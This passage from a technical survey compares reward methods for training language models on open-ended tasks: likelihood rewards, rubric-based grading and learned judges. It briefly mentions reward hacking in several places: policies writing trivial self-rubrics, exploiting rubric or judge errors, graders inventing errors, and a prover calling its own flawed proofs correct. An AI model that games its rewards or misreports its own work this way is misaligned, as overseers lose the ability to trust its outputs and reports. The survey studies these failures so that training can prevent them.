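Training with whole-answer probability as the reward produced no improvement on the proofs, as expected from the arithmetic. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. Their results are strong evidence against whole-answer probability but weaker evidence against mean token probability, which trailed log-probability by at most 0.03 on long answers and was worse mainly in perplexity on short ones.

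The more important result, in the last row, is that on long answers the best rewards only matched supervised fine-tuning, and they did so by almost eliminating the reasoning. With a chain of nine tokens, most of them formatting, the reinforcement term has almost no reasoning to train, so nearly all the learning comes from the fine-tuning term.

### Does reasoning help with long answers?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of the collapse to the untrained models. They sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems and found that longer chains for the same problem tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability. Training compares chains written for the same problem, so it favours the short ones from the first step. On mathematics problems with short answers, the chains also shrank at first but then recovered, which they never did on long answers.

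Attempts to preserve the reasoning did not make it useful. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model and a penalty for short chains both kept the chains longer, but they made the model worse at predicting the reference. Kwiatkowski and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model to write reference proofs after its own chains, to get it used to having reasoning before the answer. In later training the chains settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

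One explanation they consider is that long chains take longer to learn because it is harder to work out which of many tokens deserve credit, but then the penalty for short chains should have helped. Another is that a long answer lets the model reason internally while it writes. A simpler possibility is that a proof is already written reasoning. The program shows the model all the earlier tokens of the reference before scoring each one, so after the first lines of a proof, the next line probably depends more on them than on the chain.

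Reasoning may still be useful for long answers. Tang and colleagues found that JEPO eventually overtook supervised fine-tuning at predicting proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe those runs as about ten times longer than their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The benefit may exist but require far more computing than it does on short answers. Both groups also used a narrow measure, scoring the models on how well they predicted the reference, which is what supervised fine-tuning optimizes. If reasoning helped a model write a sound proof by a different route, perplexity would not reveal it.

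### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

*NOVER* (2025) addresses the length problem with a reward based on perplexity, which averages over tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, perplexity is 1.11 for an answer of any length. The method needs only ordinary fine-tuning data, and *NOVER* reports results 7.7% better than those of a same-size model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Averaging keeps the reward at a usable size, but it also weights every token equally, including the many that reasoning does not affect.

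*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this dilution. The chain noticeably changed the probability of only about 2–3% of the tokens in the paper's reference answers. In one case the model had to revise a paragraph in response to reviewers' comments. In one chain it worked out that a section had moved and adjusted the text, while in another it gave up. The plain average ranked the second chain higher because the first, better chain made a single section number less probable.

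Their reward finds the sensitive tokens by comparing chains. For each token j of the reference, the program calculates σⱼ, the standard deviation of its probability across the group, and turns it into a weight:

weight of token j = exp(ω · σⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ω · σₖ)

The reward is the weighted sum of the token probabilities, after a cap and a floor that stop very predictable and very unlikely tokens from adding noise. The constant ω sets how sharply the weights differ. For example, if two tokens in a 100-token answer have a σ of 0.3 and the rest do not vary, those two carry 2% of the weight in a plain average and 29% when ω is 10.

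This reward still only ranks the responses in a group against each other. Xu and colleagues saw groups in which no response revised the paragraph, yet some still received positive advantages, and training eventually collapsed. They therefore had the model write a few yes-or-no criteria for each question and discarded groups that failed too many of them. The combined method outperformed their baselines on datasets from scientific writing, medicine, contract law and finance, and reached comparable performance up to two or three times faster. Three of the four datasets have answers hundreds of tokens long, so these results are better evidence for long-form work than the short-answer benchmarks. Because the method also relies on written criteria, the results don't show that likelihood alone is enough.

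*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) applies a similar idea to the reasoning. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a detour. *GeneralThinker* uses log-probability as the reward, then adjusts the advantage token by token. It measures how probable each reasoning token is when the current model is shown the correct answer, and compares this with the token's probability under the original model without the answer. Tokens that fit the answer better get more credit. The adjustment is at most 10% of the advantage, so it can never turn a reward into a penalty.

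Compared with log-probability alone, the adjustment raised average accuracy from 31.5% to 34.0% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, and from 36.4% to 37.0% on four general ones. More than half of the first gain comes from four more correct answers on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Without limits on its size and direction, the adjustment lowered the average on the general benchmarks to 34.3%.

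### Rewarding answers that differ from the reference

VeriFree and RLPR score the chain of thought and ignore what the policy actually answered. Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) brings the policy's answer back in, so that a correct answer in different words can earn credit. For an answer a and a group of chains z₁ to z_M:

reward of a = Σⱼ P(a | zⱼ) · P(a\* | zⱼ) / Σⱼ P(a | zⱼ)

The reward for an answer *a* is an average of the reference answer's probability across reasoning chains, giving more weight to chains that also make *a* likely. If the chains that lead to "Quantum physics is not deterministic" also lead to "No", the longer answer earns nearly as much as "No". In that example from the CER experiments, 16 responses contained 10 different wordings, and all earned a positive reward.

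The reward reflects which answers tend to follow from the same reasoning, which does not always indicate partial correctness. On a counting question whose answer is 14, a response of 14 earned 0.752, 13 earned 0.313, and 94 earned almost nothing. The CER paper attributes this to 13 being close to 14, but 13 is still wrong. On average, CER did slightly better than General-Verifier, a matching model. Over six benchmarks, the 8B model trained on general questions scored 52.3% with CER and 51.8% with General-Verifier. It scored 52.5% when the reward was half CER and half rules. Computing every pairing of answers and chains made training the 4B model about 17% slower than with General-Verifier. Using 4 chains instead of 16 removed the delay, but reduced the 4B model's lead over General-Verifier from 1.0 points to 0.3.

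Open-ended tasks need more than tolerance for wording, because a policy that learns to favour one reference may lose its variety. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, found signs of this in writing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.3 on WritingBench, a test of generative writing, before any training and 53.5 after training with RLPR. Their method adds a small bonus to RLPR's reward when the policy's own answer is somewhat less probable than the reference:

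reward = 0.99 · r(a\*) + 0.01 · gap, if the gap is at most one-tenth of r(a\*)

Here r is the mean token probability after the chain, and the gap is r(a\*) minus r(a), or zero if that difference is negative. If the gap exceeds the limit, the bonus disappears. The limit rests on the assumption that two answers are probably both right if they are almost equally probable after the same reasoning. A confident policy therefore has more room to vary than an unsure one.

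With DARL, the Llama model's writing score rose to 71.6. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.9 with DARL and 67.5 with RLPR, though Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 80.7. Across seven tests of logic, coding and writing, the Qwen model averaged 9.5 points more with DARL than with RLPR. The bonus accounts for only part of that gain. Huang, Lin and colleagues also trained a version without it, which they compared on three of the tests. That version beat the RLPR model by about 6 points, and the bonus added another 3.5. Another limitation they name is that every reward of this kind needs a reference answer that somebody has already written.

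## The case for written grading criteria

A reference answer records only one good response. An examiner usually works from a marking scheme, which lists the points any good answer should make. Many researchers want to grade the policy the same way. They think expert judgment, which is hard to check as a whole, can be split into small statements that a judge can check one at a time. A language model may be unable to judge whether a reply to a doctor's question is good, but it can usually check whether the reply recommends a particular dose.

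The rubric comes from educational testing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* defines it as a set of criteria that are written in ordinary language, organized, independent of one another, and possible to check separately. In the most finely divided rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the judge decides only whether a response meets it, not how well.

### From fixed principles to a rubric for each prompt

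One forerunner is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In this method, a language model judges responses by a fixed list of written principles. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that this approach assumes a fixed set of criteria can cover everything that matters. For example, a principle about avoiding harm does not specify which dose of a drug would be harmful.

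*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, supports the objection. In one training run, the judge applied the same four criteria to every prompt, checking whether the response was correct, complete, concise and helpful. This worked less well than rubrics written for each prompt. The researchers attribute the difference to generic criteria missing the requirements and common mistakes of particular questions.

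### Writing criteria from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. Each model was given the question and the reference answer, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, and under the instructions a response missing one is invalid. Pitfalls are common mistakes on that question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum of seven.

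One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts) but recommends starting with about 150 mEq, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, that the response applies the right formula and that it recommends about 150 mEq. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. An optional criterion covers the meaning of one laboratory value, and a pitfall concerns the risk of overcorrection. A response that overlooks this risk will probably fail at least three of the criteria, so they are not independent.

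A rubric can be only as good as the material it is based on. In one chemistry example, the whole reference answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. That supports one of the seven criteria, so the model that wrote the rubric had to draw the other six from the question and its own knowledge. The question also asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and the model made explaining them an important criterion.

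### From verdicts to a reward

The judge gives each criterion a verdict, cⱼ, which is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 otherwise. In what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, the reward is the satisfied share of the total weight:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They reworded the pitfalls so that avoiding the mistake earns the points. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one earns 2.2 of 2.9 points, a reward of 0.76. RLVR is a special case of this formula in which the rubric has a single criterion, such as an exact match with the answer key, so the reward can only be 1 or 0.

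As in HealthBench's scoring, strengths can make up for failures, so a response that misses only the essential criterion still earns 0.66, even though it is invalid under the instructions. In the bicarbonate example, a response that used the right formula and the patient's data but recommended giving all 780 mEq at once could earn 1.7 of 5.3 points, or 0.32. GRPO would reinforce this dangerous advice if the other responses in the group scored lower.

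In implicit aggregation, the judge instead reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and a judge could in principle give a very low rating for one disastrous error. But the rating does not show which criteria the response failed.

### What the rubrics added

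Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, with relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Its advantage over a judge that rated responses against the reference answer was much smaller.

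GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the HealthBench test, a weakness that Su and colleagues' tests shared. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because it is multiple-choice. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller than the gain on HealthBench, but it is better evidence that the policy learned something general.

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the rubric's contribution from the reference answer's. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

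| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating without rubric or reference | 23.9 |
| Rating against the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and giving it a rubric written without one raised it by 8.1. The difference is only 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference. A rubric based on the reference answer scored about 4 points higher than either method and did as well as one written by people. Imitating the expert answers produced the lowest score in the table, so the experts' knowledge was more useful for grading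 the policy's attempts than as text to copy.

The details of the rubrics made little difference. The full rubrics scored 37.2%, the same as rubrics without pitfalls, while those without importance labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty predicting the mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write may be too vague to help. Differences this small may also be noise, because the full rubrics and the last row of the table seem to describe the same set-up, yet their scores are 1.3 points apart.

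Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less than whether it saw the reference answer. Without references, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% and 32.7% for rubrics by the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen. Rubrics also helped weaker judges. With the 7B Qwen model as judge, on separately generated medical rubrics, the trained policy scored 26.7% with a rubric and 22.0% without one. The 14B judge gained only 0.1 points, so the benefit did not shrink steadily as the judge grew.

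### Other sources of criteria

Ordinary requests to a chatbot have no reference answers, but they often contain explicit requirements. Viswanathan and colleagues turned 130,000 instructions from real conversations into checklists. They first had four smaller models attempt each instruction. A 72B model then listed the ways these attempts could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. They also tried asking a model to list the requirements directly from the instruction. When they compared 50 pairs of checklists by hand, they preferred the one based on attempts in 56% of cases and the direct one in 38%.

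To grade a response, Viswanathan and colleagues had the 72B model score each item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores. Language models are poor at checks such as counting letters, so the model also wrote a small program whenever it was confident that code could check an item exactly. The item's score was then the average of the program's result and the model's score. For training, they sampled two responses to each instruction and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They then used direct preference optimization rather than GRPO, which trains the policy to favour the better response in each fixed pair.

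Viswanathan and colleagues provide one of the cleaner comparisons of judging with and without written criteria. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.1% before training and 84.1% after training on checklists. Training with the same 72B judge but no checklist lowered its score to 76.1%. Checklist training was also the only method they tried that improved results on all five benchmarks, although a leading preference reward model did far better on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. Early versions of the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly.

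*Reinforcement Learning With Rubric Anchors* describes Rubicon, a system with more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. Training a 30B Qwen model on just over 5,000 examples raised its scores on open-ended benchmarks by 5.2%, which put it 2.4% ahead of the 671B DeepSeek-V3. Rubicon's developers also used the rubrics to make the model's prose sound less like a machine's.

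Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) aimed for criteria strict enough to separate good responses from better ones. To build *RubricHub*, a collection of about 110,000 examples from many fields, they had several models draft criteria from general principles, merged the drafts, and made the criteria harder to meet. They used the criteria first to select responses for supervised fine-tuning and then as rewards. A 14B Qwen model trained this way scored 69.3 on HealthBench. That score reflects both training stages and a newer starting model than Gunjal and colleagues used, so it does not measure how much the criteria improved.

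Meta's AdvancedIF tests how well models follow complex instructions, using criteria curated by experts. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 of its prompts, with an average of 7.4 criteria each. On 81 prompts held out from training, a 4B Qwen model's average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The responses became a third shorter, so the model did not improve simply by writing more. But *Autorubric* used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, which probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was.

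### When a rubric no longer separates the responses

A rubric that works at the start of training can become uninformative as the policy improves. The reason lies in the advantage formula. With explicit aggregation, a response's distance from the group's average reward is:

rᵢ − mean reward = Σ wⱼ(cᵢⱼ − share of the group satisfying criterion j) / Σ wⱼ

If every response satisfies a criterion, or none does, that criterion's term is zero and it doesn't affect the ranking, whatever its weight.

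GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this more serious. Suppose a policy has learned to satisfy the essential and important criteria and avoid the pitfall, and two of four responses also satisfy the optional criterion. Those two receive rewards of 1.0, and the others receive 0.9. After division, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if two responses had failed the essential criterion instead. A minor point of style can therefore affect an update as much as a safety check. The weights matter only when several criteria vary within the same group, which may help explain why removing the importance labels did so little harm.

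In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) respond by keeping the human weights for evaluation but shifting the training reward towards criteria the current policy can still learn from. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups related criteria into capabilities and concentrates on those the policy has not yet developed. On science questions, this method scored up to 7.6 points higher than reinforcement learning without that structure.

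Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, abandon assigned points altogether. They borrow a statistical model from educational testing that treats the verdicts as evidence about one hidden quantity, the response's quality q:

P(response satisfies criterion j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(q − bⱼ)))

Here bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones. A response whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of satisfying the criterion. If quality rises by one unit, the chance becomes 88% when aⱼ is 2 but only 62% when aⱼ is 0.5, so a criterion with the higher value is much better evidence of quality. A trained network predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the prompt and the criterion's wording. The method can then select the most informative criteria, which reduces calls to the judge.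 The method assumes that better responses are more likely to satisfy each criterion. This assumption would fail for a rubric that rewards both brevity and thoroughness if improving one makes the other worse.

Reweighting cannot help if the rubric omits what distinguishes the best responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue from a theoretical analysis that failure to distinguish these responses is the main cause of reward hacking, which they call over-optimization. In their account, errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage because training pushes the policy towards those responses, so a reward must distinguish excellent responses from great ones.

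An untrained policy rarely writes an excellent response, so there are few such examples to learn from. Stronger models can supply them, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained directly on these examples will misjudge the policy's own responses. A rubric can use the same examples with less risk, because it states what makes one answer better in terms the judge can apply to any response. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote criteria by comparing strong and varied answers with one another, and this reduced over-optimization.

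In *Online Rubrics Elicitation*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) update the criteria while the policy trains. They warn that the policy can exploit gaps in a fixed rubric. Their method compares pairs of responses to find further criteria, so the rubric can cover behaviour that its first author did not foresee. However, this changes the reward during training, so a fixed test is needed to confirm that a rising score means the policy has improved.

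### Writing the rubric before the answer

All these methods give the policy a reward but never show it the rubric. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the policy to write its own rubric, then answer with that rubric in its context.

They began with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the untrained model broke the required format about 20% of the time. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of three parts:

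reward = 0.3 × score on the dataset's rubric + 0.5 × score on the policy's own rubric + 0.2 × format score

A policy could cheat on the second part by setting itself a few trivial criteria. The format score therefore peaks at ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. This rules out very short rubrics, but only the score on the dataset's rubric discourages the policy from writing ten easy criteria.

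The 8B model averaged 3.87 points more on three instruction-following benchmarks than one trained only on the dataset's rubrics, and a 4B model gained 4.16 points. Some of the benefit came before any reinforcement learning. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the 8B model satisfied every constraint in 61.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning alone, while the comparison models reached at most 59.7% after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Listing the requirements first evidently helps a model meet them, regardless of the reward used.

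*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* uses rubrics to guide the policy as well as grade it. It reports average gains over RLVR of 7.0% in mathematics, 5.4% in physics and 8.4% in chemistry. The gain in mathematics suggests that rubrics can help even where a checker exists, though it does not show how much of the improvement came from the guidance and how much from the reward.

### Using a checker for part of the rubric

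A question about a picture may have an exact answer but also require the response to describe certain details correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a Huawei study, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) decide for each criterion whether a program can check it. This extends RLVR further than most rubric methods do, because programs check as much of the response as possible.

If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time, a number or the position of an object, a language model extracts that value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The model does not see the correct value, so it cannot copy it. A judge scores each of the other criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge sees a written reference but not the picture, because with the picture it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never stated it.

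The method also changes how the scores combine. Some programs give almost the same score to responses of different quality. For instance, a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9 when a program compares texts character by character. The method therefore spreads out each criterion's scores within the group before adding them up. It then sets the reward to zero if the response fails any essential criterion, or only partly satisfies two or more. The recommendation to give 780 mEq of bicarbonate would therefore get zero reward. On hard questions, every response in a group may fail an essential criterion, and the policy then learns nothing from that group.

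Yu, Wang and colleagues trained a 30B vision-language model on three collections of questions. Their method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, while RLVR on the same collections averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The gains were modest but appeared with all three collections. Most of the benchmarks test tasks such as mathematics, counting and reading charts, so the results support adding rubrics to tasks that already have checkable answers. They are weaker evidence about essays or advice, where the judge would have to assess nearly every criterion.

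The judge's errors also accumulate across a rubric. The grading model that Yu, Wang and colleagues trained reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria. If its errors were independent, it would judge every criterion in an eight-item rubric correctly only 66% of the time. The errors need not be random, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies how policies learn to exploit them.

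## The case for learned judges

A rubric is only as reliable as the model that applies it, so some researchers focus on the judge. They argue that judging is a reasoning skill, like solving equations, so the training that taught models mathematics can also teach them to judge.

Unlike a preference reward model, a generative reward model can redo a calculation or check a claim in writing before it gives its verdict. Aggarwal and colleagues treat rubric grading as a special case of this approach, because a reasoning judge can work out suitable criteria itself. Developers can also use more compute on each verdict by letting the judge reason longer or running it several times.

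### Turning judgement into a checkable task

If one of two essays has already been labelled as better, a program can easily check whether a judge picked that one, even though no program can measure how good an essay is. The judge can therefore be trained through RLVR. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without human raters.

The recipe starts with pairs of responses in which one is known to be worse. Whitehouse and colleagues used 22,000 pairs. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response reached a wrong answer. For 17,000 real chat requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, so its response partly missed what the user had asked for.

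The judge then reads the request and both responses, reasons about them and names the better one. It receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning behind the correct verdicts. A judge's verdict often changes when the responses swap places, so Whitehouse and colleagues show it each pair in both orders and reward it only if both verdicts are right. The trained judges outline criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the responses. Finally, the developer uses the judge's verdicts as the reward for a policy.

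### The cost of comparing responses

GRPO needs a numerical reward for every response in a group, but a pairwise judge compares only two at a time. Aggarwal and colleagues describe two ways to convert comparisons into rewards. In the exhaustive method, the judge compares every response with every other in both orders, and each response's reward is its average score. In the pivot method, the judge compares one randomly chosen response with each of the others, again in both orders. A pointwise judge scores each response by itself.

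| Method | Judge calls for n responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | n | 8 | 16 |
| Pairwise, one pivot | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 30 |
| Pairwise, exhaustive | n(n − 1) | 56 | 240 |

Aggarwal and colleagues trained with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, so each step takes 256 judge calls with pointwise scoring and 1,792 with exhaustive comparison. The extra calls can be worthwhile on subjective tasks, where judges are better at comparing responses than at scoring them one at a time. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a summary of the same work, reports that more judgements per group kept improving results on difficult chat prompts, but that the benefit mostly levelled off at pairwise comparison on other prompts.

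Pointwise judging takes less compute than pairwise judging and cannot depend on the order of the responses. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge on preferences, which are easier to collect than absolute scores. The judge scores the two responses of a pair separately, from 0 to 10, and is rewarded if the better response gets the higher score.

### Self-written principles and repeated votes

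*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a pointwise judge built on Google's 27B Gemma 2 model. For each request, the judge writes its own principles, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10.

Writing principles does not necessarily make a judge more accurate. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o chose the better response 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. When Liu and colleagues kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. They apparently selected those principles using the labels of the test examples, so the gain is an optimistic estimate of what better principles could achieve.

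Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on sampled judgements that ranked the best response first, leaving out examples the model always got right. They then applied GRPO with a reward of +1 when the best response received the highest score and −1 otherwise.

To get a better verdict, the developer samples the judge 32 times and adds up the scores. Each sample generates new principles, and the total can range from 32 to 320, so two responses rarely tie. A second model, which Liu and colleagues trained to recognize faulty judgements, discards the worse half of the samples. Average accuracy on four sets of labelled comparisons was 67.9% with one random sample, 71.0% with 32 samples and 72.8% with the filter, while GPT-4o scored 71.3%. On one of the sets, the 27B judge with 32 samples did about as well as a 671B model with similar training.

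One of the benchmarks, PPE, separates human preferences from correctness, so it shows where reasoning helps a judge. Choosing at random would score 50%.

| Judge | Human preferences (%) | Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no judge training | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| J1, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, one verdict | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 filtered votes | 67.2 | 63.2 |
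| Preference reward model 27B, same base as DeepSeek-GRM | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 68.0 | 76.5 |

Training improved the larger J1 model by 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on human preferences. A reward model that writes no reasoning scored highest on preferences. The 8B J1 model gained about 4 points on each, so a weaker model can learn about preferences too. But at the larger size, reasoning helped mainly on tasks with a right answer to work out, and those tasks least need a learned judge.

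The evidence on longer thinking is also mixed. R1, which writes long chains of thought, beat J1 on most of Whitehouse and colleagues' benchmarks. But Liu and colleagues found that R1 did worse on 300 examples from another benchmark than their own 236B judge, which had completed only the first stage of training. They left using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work and cited its slowness as an obstacle.

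### A grader for mathematical proofs

The strongest example of a learned judge comes from mathematical proofs. Software such as Lean can check a proof with certainty, but only if the proof is written in a formal language. Checking final answers doesn't work for many proof problems, because they state the conclusion and ask for the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, then used it to train another model to write proofs.

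DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a model to grade mathematical proofs. To build the training data, a model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The grader reads a proof, lists its problems and predicts the mathematician's score. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores, so it earns 0.5 if it gives a fundamentally flawed proof 0.5.

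The grader can earn this reward by predicting the right score for a bad proof, even if it invents the errors. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the grader's criticisms and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader predicted scores as accurately as before. The meta-verifier was used both to train the grader and to measure the improvement, so part of the rise may reflect criticisms that get higher ratings without being more accurate.

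The prover writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. If s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ the prover's own score, and m the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment, then for a correctly formatted response:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

A flawed proof earns nothing if the prover presents it as perfect, but it earns 0.24 if the prover gives it a 0 and describes the faults accurately. Only a rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1. The second term addresses the model's tendency, which Shao and colleagues had observed earlier, to call its own proofs correct even when the separate grader could easily find the flaws.

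As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by having the grader analyse each proof many times and the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a problem. Confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. These labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no rate of agreement.

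Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results also depended on a large search, so they do not isolate the effect of the training reward. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The results do show that it was hard to get a flawed proof past the grader, because the problems that the experts counted as fully solved were those whose proofs had passed all 64 gradings.

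### Reasoning in the policy instead of the judge

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether reasoning helps a policy when the judge does not reason. Their policy writes a chain of thought and then a chat reply, and an ordinary preference reward model scores the reply. They first taught the policy this format with 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then ran GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests. They also trained a counterpart to every model in the same way but without the reasoning.

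| Starting model | Chat, no reasoning | Chat, reasoning | Creative writing, no reasoning | Creative writing, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |

Reasoning improved the chat average in all four cases and creative writing in three. But the Qwen2.5 7B model scored lower with reasoning (67.3) than without it (72.8) on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. Language models graded the chat benchmarks, but on one of them human raters also preferred the reasoning version of the first Llama model.

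The choice of reward model mattered more than the reasoning. With ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, the Llama 3.1 8B policy averaged only 14.8 on chat, 20 points less than in the main experiment. With a newer version of the original reward model, it reached 39.0, but its MMLU-Redux score fell from 61.7 to 47.7. Bhaskar and colleagues' results support the view that reasoning helps with open-ended tasks, but they weaken the argument that the judge must reason too, since a reward model that outputs a single number was enough to produce these gains.

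### Training the judge on the policy's own responses

A judge may perform well on a benchmark and still misjudge responses from the policy it has to train. Aggarwal and colleagues addressed this by training a 32B Qwen3 judge on responses from Qwen3-1.7B, the policy they meant to improve. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to label the responses as correct or incorrect, and trained the judge on a balanced set of 18,774. They then used the judge, which saw no reference answers, to train the policy on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers rule-based software cannot check.

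| Source of the reward | Average on five mathematics competitions (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Best of three preference reward models | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, no judge training | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, no judge training | 41.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge, no judge training | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B judge trained on the policy's responses | 43.4 |

Every Qwen judge outperformed the preference reward models, even the one no larger than the policy. Replacing the 1.7B judge with the 32B judge added 3 points, and training the larger judge added another 1.5. Giving a trained judge the reference answers did not change the policy's score of 43.2%. The policy scored only 35.7% when rule-based software used the same answers in place of the judge.

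The source of the judge's training examples mattered a great deal. Aggarwal and colleagues trained two more 32B judges, one on responses from a Llama model and the other on responses from the larger Qwen3-8B. According to Meta, both became more accurate on responses like those they had trained on, but neither improved the policy. Training made a 32B judge 10 points more accurate but did not improve the accuracy of a 1.7B judge. A judge apparently needs to be clearly more capable than the policy, which is a problem for developers whose policy is already the strongest model available.

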